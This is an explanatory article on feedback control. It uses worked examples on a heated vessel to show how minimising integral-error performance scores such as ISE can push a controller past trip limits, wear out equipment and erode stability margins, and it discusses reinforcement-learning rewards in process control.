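# Optimising performance scores in control systems that leave out safety limits

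## Feedback control, operating limits and performance scores

Feedback control holds a physical quantity near a chosen value by repeatedly measuring it and correcting any deviation. A thermostat does this for room temperature and cruise control does it for a car's speed; a chemical plant may run hundreds of such controllers at once. Engineers judge a controller partly by a performance score, a single number that adds up how far the quantity strayed from its target, and they often use software to find the settings, or the whole control rule, with the best score. These scores usually leave out the pressure at which a relief valve opens, the temperature at which a plant shuts itself down, and how close the system is to oscillating. A controller can therefore score very well while running the system at or past its intended limits.

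### Once round the loop

In a simple temperature control system, an electric heater warms a vessel of liquid and a sensor measures the liquid's temperature. The controller subtracts this measurement from the set point, which is the temperature the operators want, to get the tracking error. It uses the error to compute a heater power, which an actuator (here, the regulator that feeds the heater) delivers. The process, meaning the vessel and its contents, warms or cools in response. Disturbances such as a delivery of cold feed also change the temperature, and the sensor measures the combined effect. Engineers call the joined process and controller a closed loop because each measurement determines the next control action and each action changes the next measurement.

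Suppose the vessel has been running at 100 °C and the operators raise the set point to 120 °C. An automatic shutdown cuts the heater if the temperature reaches 122 °C. The change immediately raises the tracking error to 20 °C, and the controller has to reduce it quickly without letting the temperature reach 122 °C.

Most industrial loops use a PID controller, whose name comes from its proportional, integral and derivative terms. With e for the tracking error and u for the controller's output, the formula is

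u = K · ( e + (1/Ti) · ∫ e dt + Td · de/dt )

where K is the gain, and the times Ti and Td set the weight of the integral and derivative terms. The proportional term responds to the present error. If K is 5 per cent of full heater power per degree, an error of 20 °C gives full power and an error of 1 °C gives 5 per cent. On its own this term never gets the vessel to 120 °C. Say the vessel needs 40 per cent power to make good its heat losses: the temperature then settles 8 °C short, at about 112 °C, because at any smaller error the heater supplies less than the vessel loses. The integral term removes the shortfall by adding up past error. As long as the temperature stays below the set point the sum grows, and the power rises with it. The derivative term turns the error's rate of change into a short forecast. With the temperature climbing at 3 °C a minute and Td at half a minute, the controller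 acts as if the vessel were already 1.5 °C warmer, and so eases off early. Tuning a PID controller means choosing K, Ti and Td.

Model predictive control (MPC) replaces the fixed formula with a calculation that the controller repeats at every sample. The controller uses a mathematical model of the process to predict the temperature a number of steps ahead for different sequences of heater power, and finds the sequence with the lowest cost. It applies only the first power in that sequence, then starts again from a new measurement. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) summarises this cycle as plan, act, measure and replan.

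A limit can enter this calculation directly. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives temperature limits as its example of a safety-critical constraint that designers can write into the optimisation. For the vessel, the controller would minimise the squared tracking error over the next N steps while keeping the predicted temperature below 122 °C at every step. This constraint protects the vessel only as well as the model predicts its temperature. Designers also have to make sure that at least one plan satisfies the constraint at each step, and there may be none if the vessel is already at 121.9 °C and still heating up. Even so, MPC can take the limit into account, whereas the PID formula has no term for it. Strict treatment of constraints is a main reason why chemical engineers turn to MPC where PID falls short, according to *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for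 Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025).

### Limits, alarms and the shutdown system

The heater's power physically cannot go below zero or above its maximum, whatever the controller computes. These are called actuator limits. Because the heater cannot remove heat, once the vessel passes 120 °C the controller can only switch the heater off and wait for the vessel to cool. While the heater runs at full power during the climb, the integral term of a simple PID controller keeps growing even though the power cannot increase. The accumulated term then keeps the power up after the vessel has reached its set point. Engineers call this integrator windup and add logic to prevent it.

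Operating limits are bounds on the process itself, and no physical stop keeps the temperature from crossing them. Guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates the normal operating limits, within which the ordinary control system should keep a plant, from the safe operating limits, beyond which a hazard begins. US federal rules (eCFR) require documentation of safe upper and lower limits for such things as temperatures, pressures, flows and compositions, and an evaluation of the consequences of deviations. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2026) found that a runaway decomposition reaction in a 2,500-gallon reactor caused the explosion that killed two workers at a caramel colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2024. Temperature limits exist to prevent this kind of event, although this one is not an example of score-driven tuning.

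An alarm only alerts an operator, who must then act on the process. On the vessel it might sound at 121 °C, so that the operator can turn the power down before production stops. How much protection this adds depends on how reliably the operator responds. According to HSE, even in a well designed system an operator typically fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and exceptional care over training and alarm design reduces this to one in a hundred at best.

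The shutdown at 122 °C, which engineers call a trip, is automatic. It is part of a safety instrumented system. HSE's *Functional safety* describes such a system as typically consisting of sensors and logic that detect a dangerous condition, and final elements, such as valves, that bring the plant to a safe state. This equipment has to be independent of the controller. If both relied on one faulty sensor that read 5 °C too low, the controller would hold the reading at 120 °C while the liquid was actually at 125 °C, and the shutdown would not trigger because its logic would receive the same 120 °C reading.

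Designers set the trip below the temperature that would damage the vessel, so reaching 122 °C normally only interrupts the batch. Under HSE's guidance, a controller should still not rely on the trip. Failures of the ordinary control system should not trigger the protective system more often than its design anticipated, and a "low demand" safety function is one that has to act no more than once a year. Suppose the trip fails one time in a hundred. If it has to act once a year, the vessel overheats unprotected about once a century. With equally reliable components, a controller that drives the vessel to 122 °C every week makes this happen about once every two years.

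The safety margin, the distance between the vessel's operating temperature and its limit, is 2 °C at the new set point. A response that overshoots by 10 per cent of the 20 °C step therefore trips the heater. This margin is tight by the standards of classical tuning. *PID Design*, a chapter of Åström and Hägglund's textbook on PID control, describes a rule by Chien, Hrones and Reswick that aims for the quickest response with 20 per cent overshoot. On the vessel, such a response would peak at 124 °C if the trip did not cut in first.

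### One number for many aims

One controller for the vessel might reach 119 °C in four minutes and overshoot to 121.5 °C, while another takes seven minutes and never passes 120 °C. Which is better depends on how much the extra minutes matter compared with the extra degrees. Engineers can debate that for a single pair, but a computer searching thousands of settings of K, Ti and Td needs a rule that ranks any two candidates. Giving each candidate a single score provides that rule. The usual scores add up some form of the tracking error over time. Integral squared error (ISE), for example, adds up the squared error, and lower is better.

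Such a number is a proxy score, a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of everything they want. The people who run the vessel want it to reach 120 °C quickly. They also want no trips, a heater that lasts, an acceptable electricity bill, and a control loop that still works well when the feed is colder than expected. Squared tracking error measures only how promptly and closely the temperature follows its set point, so a controller can score well without meeting the other goals.

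### Reinforcement learning in control terms

PID tuning chooses three numbers for a fixed formula, whereas reinforcement learning searches for the control rule itself, by trial and error and usually in simulation. This rule, called the policy, turns observations, such as the temperature and the set point, into control actions, so it replaces the controller in the loop. After each action, the learning algorithm receives a reward, which is a number computed from what happened. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as the change from 100 to 120 °C and the hour after it. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over an episode, often giving later rewards somewhat less weight.

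For a tracking task, the usual reward is the negative of the squared tracking error, so maximising the total reward means minimising a squared-error score. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) uses this reward in a collection of simulated chemical processes for testing learning controllers, with an optional penalty for abrupt changes in the control action. In one of these processes, a stirred tank reactor, an episode lasts 25 simulated minutes in 60 steps, each algorithm trains for 50,000 steps (more than 800 episodes), and the penalty for abrupt changes is zero. The set point is a concentration, which the policy controls through the temperature of the cooling water. The reaction rate depends on the reactor's temperature through an exponential term, but that temperature has no set point in this basic task, so the reward does not include it.

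PC-Gym also lets users add constraints, and actuator limits are easier to enforce than operating limits. A designer can guarantee that the cooling water stays within its range of 295 to 302 kelvin by clipping the policy's output. The reactor's temperature can't be clipped in the same way, because it depends on the actions through the dynamics of the process. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) therefore writes the full control problem with a set of allowed control actions and a separate requirement that the state stay within its bounds, at every step, with at least a stated probability. An algorithm that receives only the tracking reward solves the problem without that requirement.

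Real plants have aims besides tracking, and designers try to include them in the reward. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) analyse a policy that ran the heating network of a research factory. During production the network has to supply heat at 70 °C, and the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank has to stay between 45 and 85 °C. If it leaves that range, the building's automation switches from the policy to the older rule-based controller until the temperature is back within it. The reward is a weighted sum in which electricity, gas and maintenance are counted as monetary costs. Temperature deviations, switch-ons and short runtimes have no natural price, so the designers had to choose weights for them, using the rule-based controller as a reference.

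Over 90 simulated days, the learned policy beat the rule-based controller on summed reward, −1,345 against −1,839. Over the same period, the mean runtime of the combined heat and power units fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, and shorter runs mean more wear. That is still above the manufacturer's minimum of 3 hours, but anyone reading only the total would have missed the change. In three-day trials on the real network, the learned policy scored worse, −297 against −95, though the two runs started from different conditions, so the sums are hard to compare.

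Keeping the old controller in reserve is consistent with HSE's cautious guidance, under which a learning system that directly controls a process counts as novel and needs its own risk assessment. The guidance is undated but old, written when parts of IEC 61508, the international standard on functional safety, were still in draft.

### The neglected constraint

This problem predates learning controllers. In *PID Design*, Åström and Hägglund recommend that engineers who tune a controller by optimisation write the specifications as inequalities and optimise the most important one. They warn that a controller can be optimal by its criterion and still unsuitable "because of a neglected constraint", and that optimisation algorithms "will solve whatever criterion is formulated". The constraint they mainly had in mind was robustness, the loop's tolerance of differences between the real process and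 its model. They complain that much of the work on optimised PID tuning had disregarded it.

On the vessel, this neglect would mean asking a computer for the K, Ti and Td that minimise squared tracking error and leaving out the 122 °C limit. The computer would return three settings and a score, with no sign that anything was missing. The omission would do no harm if the fastest tracking also left a comfortable margin, and engineers have tuned many loops this way without incident. But where tracking and margin compete, giving up margin improves the score. What happens to the quantities that a score omits when an optimiser pushes the score as far as it will go, and when does the result become proxy gaming, a better score that fails the purpose behind it?

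## What integral squared error measures and what it leaves out

A tracking score depends only on the error during a test and on how a formula adds that error up. Engineers commonly use three formulas. With e for the tracking error and t for the time since the test began, they are:

- integral squared error: ISE = ∫ e² dt
- integral absolute error: IAE = ∫ |e| dt
- integral of time-weighted absolute error: ITAE = ∫ t · |e| dt

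The three scores can rank the same errors differently. Suppose one controller leaves the vessel 10 °C off target for the first minute and then holds it on target, while another holds it on target for the first minute and then leaves it 1 °C off for ten minutes. Both have an IAE of 10. The first has an ISE of 100 and the second an ISE of 10, because squaring makes large errors dominate the total even when they are brief. ITAE reverses the ranking because it gives later errors more weight, so the first controller scores 5 and the second 60. Small lasting errors add very little to ISE, so a permanent offset of 0.1 °C adds only one unit every hundred minutes.

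Because the error is squared, the score also depends on the size of the step used in the test. Lehoczky, in *The Determination of Simple Quadratic Integrals by Routh-Coefficients*, points out that the result for a unit step has to be multiplied by the square of the actual step. With the same controller, a 20 °C change on the vessel therefore gives four times the ISE of a 10 °C change, so two ISE values are comparable only if they come from the same test.

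### The search for a single figure of merit

In a US Air Force report, *Synthesis of "Optimum" Transient Response*, Graham and Lathrop (1953) looked for one number to rank the step responses of control systems. Designers at the time balanced rise time, overshoot and similar measures, and improving one usually made another worse. Graham and Lathrop wanted a criterion that was reliable across a class of systems, easy to apply, and selective, meaning able to separate good systems from slightly worse ones. They compared eight candidates on an analog computer.

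Graham and Lathrop first tested a simple loop with an adjustable damping ratio. At a ratio of 0 it oscillates forever, and at 1 it settles without overshooting. Engineers commonly considered about 0.7 best. The plain integral of the error, without squares or absolute values, was lowest at zero damping because each overshoot subtracts from the total. Graham and Lathrop dropped this criterion because a loop that never stops oscillating "could hardly be described as optimum". ISE, which they credit to a 1943 book by A. C. Hall, was lowest at a damping ratio of 0.5, which they thought not unreasonable. IAE and ITAE were both lowest at about 0.7.

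The next test was a third-order loop, with two coefficients to choose instead of one. ISE and IAE did not identify good settings, but ITAE had a distinct minimum, where the response rose quickly and overshot little. Graham and Lathrop concluded that ITAE was clearly superior. Throughout, they judged each criterion by whether its optimum gave what experienced engineers already regarded as a good response. ITAE did not always meet that standard. For loops designed to follow a steadily moving target without a lasting error, the step responses with the lowest ITAE still had large overshoots.

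*Fractional-order controller tuning via minimization of integral of time-weighted absolute error* (2025) calls minimising ITAE the predominant tuning approach. It explains that some error right after a step is unavoidable, and that ITAE, unlike the unweighted scores, gives this error little weight and so removes a reason for overly aggressive control action.

### The squared error of a second-order loop

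Graham and Lathrop's first test case is simple enough to work out by hand, and it shows exactly what ISE trades against what. After a step in the set point, the error of a standard second-order loop obeys

e″ + 2ζωn·e′ + ωn²·e = 0

where e′ and e″ are the error's first and second rates of change. The damping ratio ζ (zeta) determines the shape of the response and the natural frequency ωn its speed. Take a unit step, so that the error starts at 1 with no initial rate of change and eventually settles to 0.

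Multiply the equation by e′ and integrate over all time. The first term contributes nothing, since e′ is zero at both ends, and the integral of e·e′ is −1/2. What remains is

2ζωn · ∫ (e′)² dt = ωn²/2, so ∫ (e′)² dt = ωn/(4ζ)

Now multiply the original equation by e instead and integrate again. Integration by parts turns the first term into −∫ (e′)² dt, whose value is now known, which leaves

−ωn/(4ζ) − ζωn + ωn² · ISE = 0

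and therefore

ISE = (1/ωn) · ( ζ + 1/(4ζ) )

The ζ term grows with damping because a heavily damped loop approaches its target slowly, while the 1/(4ζ) term grows as damping falls because the loop then oscillates. Their sum is lowest where its derivative, 1 − 1/(4ζ²), is zero, which gives ζ = 0.5, as Graham and Lathrop had found.

Let the vessel's ωn be 1 radian per minute. The step from 100 to 120 °C multiplies the unit-step ISE by 20², or 400. The overshoot, as a fraction of the step, is exp(−πζ/√(1−ζ²)). *Design Criteria*, a set of course notes, gives this standard formula for this kind of loop. The table also lists IAE and ITAE for the same responses.

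| Damping ratio ζ | Peak temperature | ISE (°C²·min) | IAE (°C·min) | ITAE (°C·min²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.357 | 126.0 °C | 423 | 41.6 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 123.3 °C | 400 | 34.3 | 59 |
| 0.7 | 120.9 °C | 423 | 32.2 | 40 |
| 1.0 | no overshoot | 500 | 40.0 | 60 |

The controller with the best ISE overshoots by 16.3 per cent and would peak at 123.3 °C. It reaches the 122 °C shutdown threshold about 2.8 minutes after the change. At a damping ratio of 0.7, the ISE is less than 6 per cent higher, but the overshoot is 4.6 per cent, the peak is 120.9 °C, and the batch continues.

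Most of the score accumulates before the temperature first reaches 120 °C, so the overshoot adds little. At ζ = 0.5, about 382 of the 400 units accumulate during the climb and only 18 afterwards. At ζ = 0.7, the split is about 421 and 1. The controller with ζ = 0.5 accumulates 39 fewer units by climbing faster and 16 more by overshooting further. An error of 3 °C adds 9 units a minute, compared with 400 at the start of the climb, and the formula is the same above and below 122 °C.

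The first and third rows of the table have the same ISE, but their peaks are 5 °C apart, so a reader can't tell from the ISE alone which controller trips the plant.

IAE and ITAE both favour 0.7 over 0.5, so a designer who used either on this vessel would have avoided the shutdown, but only because of where the trip threshold lies. If the heater tripped at 120.5 °C, the 0.7 controller would fail as well, and it would still have the best IAE and ITAE in the table. ITAE even ranks the 0.5 controller, which trips the heater at the actual limit of 122 °C, marginally ahead of the one that never overshoots. Weighting the error differently changes the typical overshoot of the best-scoring controller, but none of these weightings takes the trip limit into account.

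These figures come from an idealised linear loop in which the heater can supply unlimited power and can also cool, so the real vessel would take longer to cool after an overshoot.

### Why engineers kept using it

Engineers kept using ISE despite Graham and Lathrop's verdict, largely because it is easy to calculate. Squaring the error avoids the kink that an absolute value has wherever the error changes sign, so designers can often find the optimum by calculus, as above. Lehoczky (1966) observed that engineers used squared-error criteria most often because they were the simplest to compute. He gave a method for obtaining ISE directly from the coefficients of a loop's characteristic equation, without simulating the response. Newton, Gould and Kaiser had already devoted a 419-page book, *Analytical design of linear feedback controls* (1957), to designing controllers by calculation, four years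 after the Air Force report.

Woodyatt, in *Limitations on Achievable Tracking Accuracy for Single-Input Two-Output Systems*, gives a more general reason. Signals with a finite squared integral form a space with well-behaved geometry, in which minimising ISE means finding the shortest distance to a set. Parseval's identity also lets designers compute the same integral from the loop's frequency response, so they can use whichever form is easier.

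When the set point stays fixed for a long run and only disturbances move the temperature, dividing ISE by the length of the run gives the mean squared error. This equals the variance of the temperature plus the square of its average offset from the set point. If the vessel averages 119.5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the mean squared error is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. When the average offset is zero, minimising ISE means minimising variance, which is often the goal in steady operation. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) recommends ISE for comparing controllers on varied reference signals, such as sine waves or a series of steps, and ITAE for a single step, because ITAE counts time from a definite starting moment, which a continuously changing signal doesn't have.

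*Performance Indices and Tuning in Process Control*, by Balestrino, Landi and colleagues, cites the control engineer F. Shinskey's commercial argument for IAE, which is that lost revenue is proportional to the size and duration of an error in either direction. That may be true of a product whose quality drifts gradually off specification, but it isn't true of the vessel, where an extra half degree costs almost nothing at 121 °C and stops production at 121.5 °C.

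### Faster responses and the cost of control

In the second-order formula, ωn appears only in the denominator. At a damping ratio of 0.5, doubling ωn from 1 to 2 halves the vessel's ISE from 400 to 200, and raising it to 10 reduces the ISE to 40. The peak stays at 123.3 °C because overshoot depends only on ζ. The formula sets no upper limit on ωn, so an optimiser can keep raising it to bring ISE closer to zero.

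A designer can rarely raise ωn without affecting the damping. Suppose the liquid takes about 10 minutes to respond to a change in heat and the heating element adds a lag of 1 minute. The controller is a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term), with its integral time set to 10 minutes to match the liquid. This loop has exactly the standard second-order form. Let g be the gain, measured relative to the setting that gives ωn = 1 and ζ = 0.5. Then

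ISE = 200 + 200/g

so a higher gain always improves the score. Multiplying the gain by four lowers the ISE from 400 to 250, but it also halves the damping ratio, and the peak rises from 123.3 to 128.9 °C. At sixteen times the gain the ISE is 213 and the peak is 133.5 °C. For an optimiser with only this one setting to adjust, the best score lies at infinite gain, where the response would hardly be damped at all.

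On a real vessel, the heater's maximum power limits this. At ωn = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the temperature has to rise at almost 11 °C a minute at its fastest, and at ωn = 10 it would have to rise at 109 °C a minute. If the heater can raise the temperature by at most 11 °C a minute, no controller can get the ISE below 242, the value for a climb at full speed that stops exactly at 120 °C. This limit keeps the required heating rate within what the heater can deliver, but it is unrelated to the shutdown threshold.

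Designers can also include the control action in the cost. Optimal control theory commonly uses the quadratic cost

J = ∫ ( e² + ρ·u² ) dt

where u is the control action and ρ (rho) is a weight chosen by the designer. Caltech's *Other Time Domain Specifications*, a page accompanying a control textbook, lists a criterion of this kind among those that take account of both input and output. ISE is the case ρ = 0. As ρ shrinks towards zero, control becomes nearly free, and Woodyatt notes that this "cheap control" problem is closely related to minimising ISE.

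If u directly sets the output's acceleration, the optimal loop has ωn = ρ^(−1/4) and a damping ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the value of ρ. Dividing ρ by 16 doubles the loop's speed. Jacobs (1965), in *The damping ratio of an optimal control system*, likewise found an optimal damping ratio of 1/√2 for a special class of second-order processes. With that damping the overshoot is 4.3 per cent, so a 20 °C step would peak at 120.9 °C. Penalising control effort makes the loop less oscillatory than minimising ISE alone, and here it would also avoid the trip. But the designer chose ρ to save effort, and the same controller would trip the heater after a 50 °C step to the same set point.

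### Processes that first move the wrong way

Some processes put a floor under ISE even when control is free. When an operator sends more hot liquid into a vessel through a pipe full of cold liquid, the vessel first cools and then warms. Such behaviour appears where a quick effect and a slower, stronger one act in opposite directions. Skogestad and Postlethwaite (2005), in *Multivariable Feedback Control*, give the example

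1/(s + 1) − 2/(s + 10) = (−s + 8) / ((s + 1)(s + 10))

This is a transfer function, a formula that relates the output of a process to its input through a complex variable s. The first term eventually raises the output by 1 unit. The second lowers it by 0.2 units but acts ten times as fast, so the output dips before it rises to 0.8. The numerator on the right is zero at s = 8, so engineers call 8 a zero of the process. A zero with a positive real part lies in the right half of the complex plane.

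No controller can remove the dip. Perfect tracking would require the controller to generate the inverse of the process, and the inverse of a process with a right-half-plane zero is unstable. For a stable process with one such zero at a real value z, Skogestad and Postlethwaite give the lowest possible ISE after a unit step as 2/z, which is 0.25 in the example above. *Performance limitations of non-minimum phase systems in the servomechanism problem* (Qiu and Davison, 1993) studies this limit through cheap control. A pure time delay also sets a minimum ISE, equal to the length of the delay, because nothing can reduce the error until the first correction arrives.

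The response that reaches the floor of 2/z is

y(t) = 1 − 2·exp(−zt)

The optimal response has an error of 2·exp(−zt), whose square integrates to 2/z, as required. At t = 0 the output is 1 − 2 = −1, a full step in the wrong direction. If the vessel had a zero at z = 1 per minute, the best possible ISE for the change from 100 to 120 °C would be 800. To achieve it, the temperature would have to drop immediately to 80 °C, and it would take 0.7 minutes to return to 100 °C.

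Accepting a higher ISE allows a much gentler response. The same vessel could also follow y(t) = 1 − (1 + 2t)·exp(−t), which has an ISE of 1,000, 25 per cent above the optimum. The temperature then never falls below 95.7 °C, and the excursion in the wrong direction shrinks from 20 °C to just over 4 °C. If the liquid began to solidify at 90 °C, only this gentler response would be usable, because the optimal one would cross that lower limit, even though it never exceeds 120 °C.

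Skogestad and Postlethwaite call the controller that achieves the minimum integral squared error "ideal" because this measure does not penalise control action, so the controller may be impossible to build. Ordinary controllers show the same conflict. In one of their simulations, a process with its zero at 1 settled faster as they raised the controller gain from 0.2 to 0.8, but at 0.8 the output first moved in the wrong direction by about 1.8 times the size of the step. On the vessel, that would be 36 °C. At a gain of 1, the loop becomes unstable.

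The minimum ISE depends on the process and not on the controller, so engineers can tell from a high value that tuning can't solve their problem and that they may have to change the equipment. Woodyatt makes this point but notes that practical controllers generally won't reach the minimum, because they also have to tolerate errors in the model.

### Quantities missing from the integral

Squaring removes the sign of the error. A minute at 118 °C and a minute at 122 °C each add 4 units to the vessel's ISE, although the first slightly delays a batch and the second stops it. IAE and ITAE also treat the two alike. A designer could write an asymmetric score that penalises overheating more heavily, but would need to know where the limit is to decide how large the extra penalty should be.

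The integral also merges the whole response into one total, so the peak can't be recovered from it, and engineers often report the peak separately. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) lists overshoot, rise time, settling time and final error next to IAE, and *Fuzzy expert system for the process of collecting and purifying acidic water* (2026) reports similar figures alongside all three integrals. These extra figures help a person compare finished controllers, but they have no effect on an optimiser that receives only the integral.

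ISE also leaves out wear on the equipment, because its formula uses the output of the process and not the movements of the actuator. Balestrino and colleagues point out that valves are the only moving parts in most PID loops and that poor tuning wears them out. They propose an index that adds up the absolute rate of change of the controller's output, and suggest that designers combine it with a tracking score using weights suited to the application. In their calculations, the wear index depended strongly on the controller's gain, whereas ISE and IAE depended on it only weakly. A designer who watches only the tracking score could therefore greatly increase valve movement without noticing.

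A score also doesn't show how a controller handles disturbances that were absent from the test. If the gain of the vessel's PI controller is lowered to about half (g = 0.51), the damping ratio is 0.7 and the step to 120 °C peaks at a safe 120.9 °C. Suppose that unusually hot feed arrives after the vessel has settled at 120 °C, enough to warm the liquid by 15 °C if the controller did nothing. The controller holds the rise to about 2.5 °C, but the temperature still reaches 122.5 °C and trips the heater. The error also takes far longer to die away than after a set-point change, because the controller's integral time cancels the liquid's 10-minute lag in the set-point response but not in the response to the feed. Adding a feed disturbance to the test would expose the problem, but only for disturbances of the size and kind that the designer thought to include.

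Finally, integral squared error leaves out the stability margin, which is how far the process can differ from its model before the loop becomes unstable. *IAE Optimized PID Tuning via Second Order Step Response Target Matching* (2025) reports that minimising IAE without constraints often gives poor robustness. Huba, in *Performance Measures and the Robust and Optimal Control Design*, adds that the resulting overshoot is not always acceptable, so designers often impose further constraints.

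Balestrino and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to the flatness of the score curve. They simulated processes consisting of a lag and a delay, using three published sets of tuning rules, and varied the gain as a fraction of the critical gain, at which the loop's oscillations no longer die down. ISE and IAE hardly changed between 0.3 and 0.7 of the critical gain. Three sets of rules are a small sample of the 245 in one handbook, though the curves looked alike in nearly every case. When the curve is this flat, small errors in the model or the measurements can shift the apparent minimum. Balestrino and colleagues warn that an optimiser, particularly one that retunes a running plant, may settle close to the critical gain without significantly changing the score. They would rather keep a poor or default tuning than use the "optimal" gain.

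## How minimising tracking error uses up stability margin

Feedback can destabilise a process because its corrections arrive late. When the vessel's temperature swings slowly around 120 °C, the controller cuts the heater's power while the liquid is too warm and raises it while the liquid is too cool, so the swing dies away. If the swing is fast, the extra heat arrives so late that the liquid is already too warm. At the frequency where this lag reaches half a cycle, every correction adds to the swing. The oscillation then grows if the swing is larger after passing through the controller and process, and dies away if it is smaller.

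### Gain margin, phase margin and maximum sensitivity

The loop gain at a given frequency is the factor by which the controller and process together multiply an oscillation on one trip round the loop. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain could rise before an oscillation sustains itself. The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees of a cycle, that would make an oscillation sustain itself at the frequency where the loop gain is exactly 1. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) gives a gain margin of two and a phase margin of 45 degrees as typical requirements in flight control.

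A loop can meet both requirements and still be fragile, because a real process may change its gain and its lag at the same time. A third measure covers such combinations. Engineers draw the loop's response as a curve in the complex plane, with the loop gain as the distance from the origin and the lag as the angle. A self-sustaining oscillation corresponds to the point −1. With L for the loop's response at a given frequency, the sensitivity function is

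S = 1/(1 + L)

Its size, |S|, is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at that frequency, so values below 1 mean that the controller helps and values above 1 mean that it makes things worse. The maximum sensitivity, Ms, is the largest value of |S|, and 1/Ms is the shortest distance from the curve to the point −1. Grauer gives the inequalities by which Ms guarantees the other two margins:

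- gain margin ≥ Ms/(Ms − 1)
- phase margin ≥ 2 · arcsin(1/(2Ms))

An Ms of 2 guarantees a gain margin of at least 2 and a phase margin of at least 29 degrees. An Ms of 1.4 raises these minimums to 3.5 and 42 degrees. A loop can have good gain and phase margins and still have a high Ms.

Every increase in the gain of the vessel's PI controller lowers the ISE and raises Ms. The table uses the same idealised loop and relative gain g as before. Its last column gives the extra delay, for instance from a slow sensor, at which the loop becomes unstable.

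| Relative gain g | ISE (°C²·min) | Peak temperature | Ms | Phase margin | Delay that destabilises the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 592 | 120.9 °C | 1.28 | 65° | 148 s |
| 1 | 400 | 123.3 °C | 1.47 | 52° | 69 s |
| 4 | 250 | 128.9 °C | 2.28 | 28° | 16 s |
| 16 | 213 | 133.5 °C | 4.15 | 14° | 4 s |

Raising g from 1 to 16 cuts the ISE by almost half and the tolerable delay from more than a minute to 4 seconds. If the real sensor has a 20-second delay, the first two controllers still work, while the other two oscillate more and more widely until the heater reaches its power limits. The ISE column doesn't show this risk because the simulated test has no sensor delay. The gain margin doesn't show it either, because it is infinite in all four rows. Without the delay, the lag in this loop never quite reaches half a cycle.

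### Bode's sensitivity integral

A designer might hope to make |S| small at every frequency. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral rules this out. For a stable loop whose response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, as that of nearly every physical loop does,

∫ ln|S| dω = 0

where ω (omega) is the frequency and the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Engineers call this the waterbed effect.

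Suppose the temperature around the vessel drifts up and down over an hour and would move the liquid by 10 °C either way without control. The controller reduces this to about 1.1 °C with g = 1 and to less than 0.1 °C with g = 16. Now suppose a feed pump cycles every minute and a half and would move the liquid by 0.5 °C without control. The swing stays at about 0.5 °C with g = 1, but with g = 16 the controller amplifies it to just over 2 °C, which is enough to trip the heater.

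Minimising ISE favours this exchange. By Parseval's identity, the vessel's ISE after the 20 °C step is

ISE = (400/π) · ∫ |S|²/ω² dω

Dividing by ω² gives low frequencies far more weight than high ones, because a step consists mostly of low-frequency components. Reducing |S| at low frequencies therefore lowers the tracking error a lot, even if |S| rises at higher frequencies, where it adds little to the error. Because the formula adds up the weighted |S|² over all frequencies, it puts no bound on Ms, the peak of |S|.

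In his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, Stein (2003) treats Bode's integral as a conservation law. He calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. He also describes a designer who sets a few weights and leaves the digging to an automatic tool, without checking what has happened to the loop. He writes that many of the unpleasant surprises in automated design come from letting the tool dig too deep, so that dirt piles up at high frequencies "where it cannot be supported".

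The frequency range is infinite, but Stein argues that a designer still can't spread the dirt in a layer too thin to matter. A thin layer requires the loop to follow its design very precisely over a wide range of frequencies, and physical systems don't do that. Beyond some frequency, which he calls the available bandwidth, unmodelled vibrations, sampling and power limits make the response unpredictable. The hardware sets this frequency, so changing the controller can't raise it.

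If the process is unstable on its own, the integral equals a positive number instead of zero, so amplification must outweigh suppression. Stein's example is the X-29, a research aeroplane with forward-swept wings that diverged in pitch without active control. Using Bode's integral and an idealised shape for S, he estimated the lowest Ms that any controller could achieve. Grauer's version of the estimate is

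Ms = exp((π·p + Ω1)/Ωa)

where p is the rate at which the aircraft diverges, Ω1 the frequency up to which it must track well and Ωa the available bandwidth. With Stein's values of 6, 3 and 40 radians per second, Ms is 1.73, whereas guaranteeing a phase margin of 45 degrees takes an Ms of about 1.31. According to Stein, the design teams had argued for years over who was doing something wrong. Grauer doubts the figure of 40, since the aircraft's structural vibrations began nearer 70 radians per second, but putting 70 into the formula still gives 1.37. In the six published models that Grauer examined, the phase margin fell from about 49 to 35 degrees as the aircraft became more unstable.

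### PI controllers tuned for the lowest error

The vessel's PI controller had one adjustable setting. Åström and Hägglund give a fuller test in *PID Design*, where an optimiser chooses both settings of a PI controller to minimise IAE after a sudden disturbance at the process input. The process is a lag of one time unit followed by a pure delay L.

| Delay L | Lowest IAE | Ms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 3.3 |
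| 0.5 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 15 | 1.9 |

Åström and Hägglund call Ms below 1.8 "a fairly modest robustness requirement", and none of the six controllers meets it. The shortest delay gives the most fragile loop because it lets the optimiser use the highest gain. If the time unit is 10 minutes, the first row describes a process with a 10-minute lag and a 2-minute delay. Its optimal controller becomes unstable if the process responds about 54 per cent more strongly than the model, or if the delay is 2.9 minutes instead of 2. Errors of this size are plausible because pipes foul and flows change.

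A control loop can look good in simulation and still have a small stability margin. Åström and Hägglund give the example of the Ziegler–Nichols rules, tuning formulas from 1942 that engineers still use widely. Simulated responses under these rules look reasonable, and the fragility doesn't appear until the simulation is repeated with altered parameters.

### Optimising under a limit on Ms

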